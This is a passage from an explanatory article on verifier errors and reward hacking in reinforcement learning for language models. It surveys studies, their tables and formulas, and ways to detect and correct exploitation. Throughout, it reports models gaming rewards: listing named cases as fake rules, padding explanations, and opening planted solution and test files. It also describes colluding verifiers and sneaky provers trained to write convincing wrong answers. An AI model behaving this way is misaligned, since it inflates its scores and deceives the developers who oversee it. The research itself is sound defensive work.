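A list that names train0 fails because the renamed puzzle contains no train0. A developer needs only the model's final answer for this test, so it works on models whose weights and reasoning are hidden. The test also catches answers that are phrased as rules but only list individual cases. GPT-5 once wrote a rule saying that a train goes east if it has one particular named car, or another named car, and so on through the puzzle.

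A correct rule that refers only to properties can't fail because of renaming, so $f$ is effectively zero. The catch rate $t$ is less certain, because an answer that described each eastbound train exactly, without using names, would still pass after renaming even though it didn't state the general pattern.

The table below gives results for the 250 hardest of the benchmark's 1,000 puzzles. The last column is the rounded sum of the other two.

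| Model | Real solutions | Shortcuts | Pass the loose check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 23.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7.2% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0% | 2% |

With only the loose check, GPT-5 nano would appear much better than GPT-5 at these puzzles. Across all 1,000, nano took 368 shortcuts and GPT-5 took 4.

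Helff and colleagues blame the shortcuts on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which automatic checks supply the reward. None of the models trained without RLVR took any shortcuts. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts either. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR training, took 13.

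Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the loose checker and the other by the stricter renaming check. In the run rewarded by the loose checker, both checkers' scores rose together until about step 250. The loose score then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run rewarded by the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

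The renaming check therefore removed this shortcut, but once it became the reward, it was no longer an independent test. The gap in the second run could be near zero even if the model had learned a shortcut that survives renaming. A developer would need a third checker to look for one.

### Rubric judges against a panel

Open-ended medical and scientific questions have no equivalent of renaming, so the stricter checker usually has to be another model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on such questions, each with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. During training, one judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met.

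The stricter checker was a panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as incorrect only if all three models rejected it.

Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only the criteria that the training judge marks as met at one checkpoint and had marked as unmet at the previous one, 25 steps earlier:

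$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

Suppose four criteria are newly credited, with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. If the whole panel rejects the first and the last, the exploitation rate is 6/10, or 60%. The measure counts only new credits, so it excludes points that the model already earned at the previous checkpoint.

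The table compares a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The third column gives the share of all criteria that each judge wrongly credited in the untrained model's answers, according to the panel's majority vote.

| Training judge | Subject | Wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
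| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The exploitation rate rose by a similar amount when Mahmoud and colleagues trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter models on the medical questions. The model trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, where its score peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Each of these training runs used a single random seed.

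Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. The flat rates under the strong judge don't quite establish that some exploitation remains. The measure selects verdicts that have just changed from unmet to met, and some of these changes will be ordinary grading mistakes, so the rate would be above zero even if the generator had learned nothing about the judge's weaknesses. Such mistakes less easily explain the rise under the weak judge.

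The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving a drug's dose but not the required warning. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer did not state. In most of the rest, the answer covered the right topic but missed the specific point.

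The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so this comparison couldn't reveal flaws in the rubrics. To look for those, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the model before and after training with the strong judge on medical questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

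About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being true or for leaving something out, so the generator could gain more by adding material than by checking it. The reversal may be so large partly because the judges who compared answers without rubrics were told to mark down long answers with several errors. Even so, two checkers can agree closely while both use a standard that leaves out part of what the developer wants.

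### A gap that did little harm

A gap can also be large without making the model noticeably worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models that differed only in the tests used for reward. One model in each pair used the original tests for each programming problem, about three on average. The other used a separate set of about 105 extra tests per problem.

After 400 steps, across five pairs of runs, the training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On new problems, however, the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Both models had improved on their starting point. The new problems were scored with the extra tests, so any bias in the scoring should have favoured the model trained with those tests.

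About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra tests, and this share did not grow during training. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so the original tests inflated the score, but the generator learned little from them. The share did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, although the evidence from one of them was weak.

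In the earlier cases, by contrast, the gap widened during training. How the gap changes is therefore more informative than its size. A steady gap may mean only that the reward was too high from the start, while a widening one suggests that the generator is learning to satisfy the weaker checker. Neither proves that the model got worse. To show that, the developer needs an outside measure of the model's answers, and preferably a matching run with a better reward.

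The study also measured how often the extra tests were right. It audited all 2,821 programs from the 1.5-billion-parameter runs that were accepted but failed the extra tests, and confirmed bugs in only 47.57% of them. In the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem had ruled out, expected a different convention or hit a resource limit. The confirmed share was 68.84% under the first version of the audit rules and fell as the rules excluded more test defects. If 15% of accepted programs fail the extra tests and about half of those have real bugs, roughly 7% of accepted programs are known to be wrong, and counting every failure as a bug would double that estimate.

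### When both checkers make the same mistake

Defective tests raise $f$ and exaggerate the inflation. They may be especially common when a language model writes the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected a known good solution.

Mistakes that the stricter checker shares with the training verifier lower $t$ and hide inflation. In the formula, $t$ is the stricter checker's catch rate on wrong answers that the training verifier accepted, which can be much lower than its catch rate on wrong answers in general. Suppose the stricter checker in the opening example catches 90% of all wrong answers but only half of the 120 that the training verifier accepted. It would reject 60 wrong answers and 34 correct ones, for a disagreement rate of 11.75%. A developer who still used 0.90 for $t$ would estimate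 the inflation at 7.9%, about half the true figure.

Adding judges helps less than it would if their votes were independent. Gupta and Joshi report a finding by Kohli (2026) that nine leading models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Under the standard formula for averaging equally correlated votes, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges.

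Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel against medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies passes and failures, with 100 as a perfect score. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, so the panel was hardly a stricter checker on this test. The weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5, which supports comparing it with the panel. But the small gap between the strong judge and the panel could reflect shared mistakes as well as accuracy.

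Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because they count a credit as incorrect only when the whole panel rejects it. The rates would be lower bounds if the panel never unanimously rejected a criterion that an answer had met. But the panel doesn't match the experts perfectly, so some of its unanimous rejections may be wrong.

A checker can also lose its advantage as the generator improves. In a side experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, two strong models tried, without running any code, to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the original tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct program the higher score 89% of the time when the wrong ones came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only 62% of the time for programs it had written itself. MiMo-v2.5-Pro fell from 79% to 64%. Each judge also did poorly on the other's programs, so a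 stronger generator's errors may be harder to spot, although the experiment couldn't rule out that judging their own work also had an effect.

Keeping a judge out of training doesn't fully protect it either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which generators trained against reasoning models learned to write text that also fooled the independent "gold" judge, with a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. The training judge and the gold judge must have shared some weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted reward alongside the training reward, and measuring the verifier's error rates on the generator's own answers at the start and end of training.

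### What the training record cannot settle

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, in general, a developer can't avoid the second checker by studying the training run more closely. They assume that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct answer. They also assume a very complete record, including every prompt, answer and verdict, as well as the model's weights, probabilities and updates.

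The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, every answer the verifier accepts is correct, while in the second, some accepted answers are wrong. Everything else is the same, including the starting model and the random choices made during training.

1. Both runs start with the same model, so they draw the same first prompt and produce the same answer.
2. The verifier gives the same verdict in both, because the verdict depends on the answer and not on the hidden truth.
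3. The same verdict leads to the same update, so the two models remain identical.
4. The argument repeats at every step, so the complete records are identical.

Any alarm that depends only on the record therefore goes off in both worlds or in neither, so if it detects the errors in the second world, it also raises a false alarm in the first.

Suppose the verifier accepts answers X and Y, and we know that only one is correct. The record is the same whichever it is, so an update that makes Y less likely could remove an error or suppress the right answer. Moya and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that no method working from the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The proof also covers methods that penalize moving too far from the starting model.

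The result concerns guarantees that hold no matter which answers are correct. Extra knowledge about the task can rule out some of these possibilities. Helff and colleagues, for example, knew that a real rule must survive renaming, which they could not have learned from the loose checker's verdicts. A stricter checker also rules out some possibilities, but the argument still applies to any answer that both checkers accept.

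Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a detector that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the generator wrote answers with the rubric in its instructions, and they measured how much less likely the same answers were without the rubric. This difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the generator learns to meet the rubric without being shown it.

With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The judge's own scores showed no such warning sign. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the method relies on information beyond the verdicts, namely the generator's understanding of the rubric. The method could miss the problem if that understanding is wrong or the rubric omits something important.

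### Audits that measure and correct the errors

An audit finds out whether an accepted answer is really correct, for instance by having an expert read it. Audits can replace the assumed error rates in the correction formula. In the opening example, the developer could audit random samples of both the 142 disputed answers and the 658 that both checkers accepted. On average, 76% of the first sample and 1.8% of the second would be wrong. Weighting these by the size of each group gives

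$$0.1775 \times 0.76 + 0.8225 \times 0.018 \approx 0.15$$

Auditing only the disputed answers would miss errors that fool both checkers. Finding those errors takes a fairly large sample of the answers both checkers accept, since 50 audits from that group would turn up less than one wrong answer on average.

Moya and colleagues also use audits to change training. Let $g$ be the gradient of the acceptance rate, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. Let $h$ be the gradient of the probability of producing an accepted error, estimated from audits. Simply moving against $h$ could also reduce correct answers, so their method first removes the part of $h$ that points along $g$:

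$$h_\perp = h - \frac{h\cdot g}{g\cdot g}\,g, \qquad \text{update} = g - \lambda h_\perp$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Because $h_\perp$ is at right angles to $g$, the correction does not change the immediate growth in acceptance. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so if the correction reduces accepted errors, it must increase accepted correct answers by the same amount.

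In an invented model with two weights, let $g = (2, 0)$ and $h = (1, 3)$, so $h_\perp = (0, 3)$. The gradient for correct answers is $g - h = (1, -3)$. An ordinary update along $g$ raises errors and correct answers by 2 units each. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the update becomes $(2, -1.5)$, so errors fall by 2.5 and correct answers rise by 6.5. Acceptance grows by 4 in both cases. With $\lambda$ below about 0.22, errors would still increase, but more slowly.

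The formal guarantee requires audits that cover every accepted error the model produces and a correction strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards errors. Partial audits can work if the errors they find point in roughly the same direction as the rest.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited during training, and 95.2% when one in four was.

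These conditions suited partial auditing. The audits were always right, and the prompts offered one obvious shortcut, so the errors the audits found were probably much like those they missed. The same audit rate might achieve much less with rubric judges, because they make several kinds of mistake and even experts disagree about some verdicts.

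## Can a verifier be tested for exploitable errors before training?

Audits during training find an error only after the generator has begun to earn reward from it. Finding the error before training would take fewer resources. An obvious test is to have the verifier grade a fixed set of labelled answers and count its mistakes, but this can easily miss a rare error. The generator may still exploit that error, because training produces far more answers than the test contains and moves the generator towards whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

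Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the untrained generator's answers contains a pattern that fools the verifier. A test set of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of missing the pattern, and finding one example would add 0.1 percentage points to the measured error rate. A training run that samples 512 answers at each of 400 steps would produce the pattern about 200 times even if the generator never changed, and GRPO can reinforce it each time.

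### More accurate but easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested verifiers both on fixed answers and in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on mathematics problems and compared several language models as verifiers, three of which are shown in the table. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. Both were measured on answers that a rule-based checker had failed to recognise as correct. The fourth column averages the published results for six kinds of deliberately bad answer.

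| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Bad answers accepted | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 18% | No |
| The same model, trained to verify | 0.73 | 0.62 | 22% | Yes |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% | No |

Training the small model to verify made it more accurate, but the generator learned to exploit it. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply above GPT-4o's grades for the same generator, and those grades later fell steeply. Testing with deliberately bad answers correctly found no problem with xVerify, but it also flagged the untuned model, which the generator never exploited. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator wasn't strong enough to find the untuned model's weaknesses.

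Accuracy is still of some use. Mahmoud and colleagues used two judges. Before training, one agreed with the outside panel on 76–82% of verdicts and the other on 92%, and exploitation rose only with the less accurate judge.

### Fuzzing a verifier

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many altered inputs and looking for the ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers for arithmetic answers, short programs and tool calls (structured requests to use software such as a calendar). The fuzzer starts from a task with a known solution and changes the answer in a specific way. Some changes leave the answer correct, such as writing a fraction in an equivalent form, while others make it wrong, such as removing a field from a tool call or making a program handle only the visible test cases.

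The fuzzer's changes are known, so every answer is labeled right or wrong. Ray then used differential testing to compare verifiers with planted bugs to stricter ones.

Over ten runs, the buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict verifiers accepted none, but this was almost guaranteed because Ray designed the changes, the bugs and the strict checks around the same list of mistakes. The effects of individual repairs are more useful. The buggy arithmetic verifier accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut that to 28, adding a check for contradictory answers left it at 28, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero.

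Ray also tested three existing open-source tools:

- math-verify, a checker for mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right value but didn't present it as the final answer, so whether this is a bug depends on what the developer wants to require.
- A checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the full set, compared with 90 for math-verify.
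- jsonschema, which checks the structure of data, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls. It couldn't parse any of them, so the test says nothing about how it would treat a readable but wrong one.

Ray imitated training by having a simple learning program choose among fixed answer templates. With the buggy arithmetic verifier, the program's reward reached 0.97, but only 17% of its answers passed the strict verifier. The experiment didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how often a real generator would write answers that only the buggy verifier accepts.

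### Sampling the generator before it trains

An audit can avoid that problem by using the generator's own answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem, then calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

The audit located the errors well. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on problems flagged as leaky failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. Across all the problems, the rank correlation between the audit's score and the share of rewarded programs that later failed these tests was 0.80. With two other small models, it was 0.81 and 0.70. The audit probably worked because the generator mostly kept making its original mistakes. It didn't predict harm, which was slight.

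Sixteen samples can also be too few. On one problem, only four of the sixteen programs passed the original tests. All four also passed the extra tests, but that result is consistent with a true leak rate as high as 60%. More than half of the programs later rewarded on that problem failed the extra tests.

### An audit against an exact standard

To find out whether an audit predicts harm, researchers need to know the true reward of every answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a computer can calculate this reward. Each policy in the task allows or blocks an AI agent's use of a tool, using an ordered list of rules about ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. The generator sees a situation and the policy's decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision.

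A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if no smaller part of it would do. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the computer can check them all and list every minimal sufficient reason. Let $E$ be the features that an explanation cites, $M$ a minimal sufficient reason and $U$ all the features that appear in at least one such reason. Then

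$$P = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|}, \qquad Q = \max_M \frac{|E \cap M|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{true reward} = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. $P$ falls when the explanation cites irrelevant features, and $Q$ falls when it omits necessary ones. In one explanation from training, the generator cited eight features, of which three mattered. $P$ was 3/8 and $Q$ was 1, so the true reward was 0.55. A verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient gave it full marks.

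That was one of seven types of faulty verifier in the study. Before training, the researchers can audit the verifiers on artificial explanations for 60 situations. These include faithful explanations, partial ones, padded ones that cite every feature, and ones that cite only irrelevant features. The audit produces two main numbers.

- Selection error is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards, with a tie counting as half. Zero is perfect, and a coin flip would score 0.5.
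- The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average true reward. Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

Selection error matters more for training, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change GRPO's updates.

### Four patterns of training

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps against each verifier, using a simple algorithm with group-relative advantages like those in GRPO. The starting model had a true reward of 0.731 on new policies, and training with the exact reward raised it to 0.871 on average. Where the last column has two figures, they come from separate runs.

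| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Ignores irrelevant features (recall only) | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| The same, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
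| The same, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The generator hacked the first two verifiers by learning to cite more features, which could never lower its score. In one run, the sufficiency verifier's score on new policies reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The explanations didn't get longer, so a check on length would have missed the change.

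The decision-only verifier gave the generator little information because nearly every explanation stated the right decision. All the answers in a group usually got the same score, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

Random misreading weakened the signal. With ten features, a 15% error rate per feature affects about 80% of explanations. Here the verifier underrated the generator, so it did not inflate the reward. The last three verifiers did little harm because they mostly ranked explanations correctly, even when their scores were too high or too low.

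### Did the audit predict the damage?

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward. They fitted it with

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps that produce an update, which a developer can estimate from a short trial run. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so they conclude that optimism does more than twice as much damage for the same amount of misranking that reaches the generator.

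That comparison depends heavily on $u$. Refitting the 13 published results with $s$ alone gives slopes of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. The recall-only verifier and the one with 15% misreading had almost the same selection error and did similar damage (0.18 for recall-only, 0.19 and 0.22 for 15% misreading). The clearest difference in these runs is that the damage did not show in the optimistic verifier's score.

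The fit was also retrospective, since the audit figures in the table date from after the first set of training runs. An earlier audit of most of the verifiers had found similar selection errors, but it didn't include the language-model judge, so the judge's harmless result wasn't a true forecast.

The fairer test is a replication that used different software, two models of about 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini) and several training settings. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten comparisons, and in seven of them the damage exceeded two standard errors. Arunkumar and colleagues also registered a prediction that the generator would exploit the recall-only verifier by citing more features. It did, and the damage was 0.122. A 15% misreading rate did damage of only 0.018 and 0.012 in two runs, so here the optimistic verifier did look worse.

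The audit was much less successful at predicting the size of the damage. For the first replication runs, the formula predicted 0.311 for the sufficiency verifier and 0.389 for the decision-only one, but the actual figures were 0.084 and 0.033. Changes to the number of trainable weights, their numerical precision or the compression of the base model didn't explain the difference. The damage also depended on the generator's starting ability, which an audit of the verifier alone can't detect. With a weak Phi model as the generator, the sufficiency verifier did no measurable damage (0.017), but it did after the model had more preliminary training (0.087).

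The audit therefore seems useful for ranking verifiers and warning about the kind of failure, at least on this task with small models. An 8-billion-parameter model didn't fit on the hardware. Training on 14 real access policies was uninformative because the task was too easy, although the audit gave similar readings there.

### Planting a loophole

A fuzzer can show that a verifier has a loophole, but not whether a particular model would use it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tests whether models use a loophole by planting the same one in 89 programming and system-administration tasks. The loophole is an extra folder containing the reference solution and the tests. Software logs any access to those files, so nobody has to judge whether the model cheated.

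The table shows the percentage of completed runs in which the model accessed the files, under increasingly specific instructions.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended shortcuts | Avoid an information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
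| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The first column is hard to interpret because a note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them, so some of these runs may reflect ordinary exploration. The second column is more informative because developers can tell a model not to cheat but can't describe loopholes they don't know about. All the rates are lower bounds on overall cheating, since the software logs only the planted loophole.

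A model that copies the reference solution may submit a correct answer, which the verifier should accept. Fuzzing the answers would not reveal the copying, but the planted folder shows how the model got its answer.

The result may not carry over to other loopholes. Roth and colleagues also tested four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where passing the tests requires violating the instructions. GLM-5.2 cheated least of the four, although it had cheated most on the planted loophole. They tested only finished models, so the rates don't show how quickly a generator would learn to use a loophole that training rewarded.

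### Errors the search didn't reach

The main objection to any audit before training is that it covers only the errors its search can reach. For example, the padded explanations in Arunkumar and colleagues' audit closely resemble what the generator later learned to write, so the audit could measure the verifier's weakness to padding. Without them, the audit might have rated the same verifier much better. In a small simulation with a fixed set of auditable errors, Moya and colleagues found that the trained model hacked less often when the audit covered a larger share of the errors the model made at the start.

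A stronger search for exploits, described in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), uses one language model to attack a verifier and another to repair it. A third model then attempts the task honestly, and the loop discards the repair if this attempt fails. Without a varied set of honest attempts, one repair blocked a legitimate programming tool along with the exploits. When the attacks stop working, the procedure labels the task "robust against the current hacker", but a better attacker might still find exploits.

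The second objection is that the verifier may change after the audit. When the generator and verifier train together, a clean result describes only the starting verifier. During training, for instance, Chen and Pan's shared image judge became much worse at ranking a fixed set of examples. Repeating the original test would catch that kind of decline, but not new weaknesses that appear only on the generator's latest answers.

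Auditors can keep testing with current answers and the current verifier. Researchers have tested parts of this approach. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), the attacker can read the verifier's code and searches for exploitable errors again after every accepted repair. The verifier changes through these deliberate repairs, not through joint training with a generator.

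Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested repeated audits during GRPO in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. A lightweight verifier graded every answer, and a reliable but resource-intensive one checked about a third of the accepted answers at each step. The starting models were already reward hacking on about a quarter of their attempts.

The size of the penalty for a detected hack mattered. Suppose a pass earns 1.2 and a failure 0.2, and the only accepted answer in a group of four is a hack. Its reward is 0.75 above the group average, so training reinforces it. Cutting its reward to 0.2 makes all four rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. Cutting it to −0.8 puts it 0.75 below the average, so training discourages the hack as strongly as it would have reinforced it. In general, if a pass earns $a$ and a failure earns $b$, a detected hack should earn $2b-a$ to produce this exact reversal.

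The choice of answers to check also mattered. Li, Wang and colleagues checked the groups with the fewest accepted answers first, because a lone accepted hack gets the largest advantage. On programming problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, this order reduced cheating to close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, left cheating at 36–52% and used about twice as many checks. On a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model, the targeted method used 28% as many checks as checking every accepted answer, and its accuracy was within about two points.

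The cheap verifier stayed fixed throughout, and the experiments assumed that the expensive one was always right. Chen and Pan came closest to testing a changing verifier. They used occasional outside scores with a shared judge, which limited the damage but checked only images the generator happened to make. None of these studies repeated an adversarial search for new weaknesses while the generator and verifier trained together.

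## Does it help to give the generator and the verifier opposed goals?

Repeated audits need someone outside the training run to keep looking for new weaknesses. A developer could instead train the verifier to do this by rewarding it for finding faults in the generator's answers, which gives the generator and verifier opposed goals.

The argument for opposed goals is that they remove the shared incentive to collude. If both roles earn reward whenever the verifier accepts an answer, any update that makes the verifier more lenient raises both rewards, until it approves everything. But the two rewards add up to a constant if one role's gain is always the other's loss, so no update can raise both.

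### A small inspection game

An invented game shows how far this argument holds. The generator gets a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts its answer. It can do honest work, which subtracts 0.3 from its reward and always produces a right answer, or bluff, which subtracts nothing and always produces a wrong one. The verifier can approve without looking, or check, which subtracts 0.2 from its reward and always reveals whether the answer is right. The last two columns give the verifier's reward under two rules: 1 for each answer it accepts, or +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one.

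| Generator | Verifier | Generator earns | Verifier earns, paid for acceptance | Verifier earns, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Approves unchecked | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest | Checks | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bluffs | Approves unchecked | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Bluffs | Checks | 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

When reward depends on acceptance, the verifier always earns more by approving answers without checking them than by checking. Once it approves everything, the generator earns 1 by bluffing and only 0.7 by being honest. Both roles then earn the maximum reward even though every answer is wrong.

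Under accuracy pay, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the verifier never checks, the generator bluffs; if the generator bluffs, checking pays; if the verifier always checks, honesty pays; and if the generator is always honest, checking wastes 0.2. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which neither role can gain by changing. Let $c$ be the share of answers the verifier checks and $h$ the share that are honest. The generator is indifferent when bluffing earns the same as honesty, and the verifier is indifferent when approving unchecked earns the same as checking:

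$$1 - c = 0.7 \;\Rightarrow\; c = 0.3, \qquad h - (1-h) = 0.8 \;\Rightarrow\; h = 0.9$$

So the verifier checks 30% of the time and the generator is honest 90% of the time. Of every 100 answers, 10 are bluffs, and 7 of those get through unchecked. The verifier accepts 97 answers, but only 90 of them are right. Bluffing has fallen from 100% to 10%.

Raising the stakes for the verifier to +2 for a correct verdict and −2 for an incorrect one halves the bluffing rate to 5%. At equilibrium, this rate equals the reward the verifier gives up by checking, divided by the difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect verdict. Real training may not reach this equilibrium, since two learners that adjust to each other in small steps can circle around it.

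Rewarding the verifier for accuracy also leaves the two roles with some common interest, because both are rewarded when the verifier approves honest work. If the developer made their goals strictly opposed by rewarding the verifier for every rejection, it would reject everything, including correct answers. Preventing that requires checking whether each rejection was justified, so opposed goals still require an outside source of truth, just as accuracy rewards do.

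Economists studied a similar problem long before language models. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole analysed an organisation in which an owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor may find evidence that would cost the worker money, and the worker can offer a share of that money in return for silence. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it. A generator can't bribe a verifier, but when the two share a reward, the verifier can likewise gain by staying silent about a fault. Tirole's supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it, whereas a language model can also describe a fault that isn't there.

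### Provers that try to fool the verifier

Anil and colleagues brought this kind of game to machine learning in 2021 with prover-verifier games, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that an answer is right. They proved that some versions of the game have much better equilibria than others, and tested the idea on toy problems. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to language models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics.

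Their prover is a single model with two roles, which its prompt selects. The helpful prover earns reward for solutions that are right and convincing, and the sneaky prover for solutions that are wrong and convincing. The verifier is a separate, much smaller model that scores how convincing a solution is. Training alternates between them in rounds:

1. A fresh verifier learns from labelled solutions to score right ones above wrong ones. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong.
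2. The verifier's weights stay fixed while the prover trains against it in both roles.
3. The new prover's solutions join the next verifier's training data.

Let $V'$ be a solution's score minus the average score for the same problem and role. In the version that worked best, a solution with $V'$ above zero earns $+V'$ if its correctness matches the assigned role and $-V'$ if it doesn't. Every other solution earns −1. A wrong solution that scores 1.5 above average therefore earns the sneaky prover 1.5 and the helpful prover −1.5.

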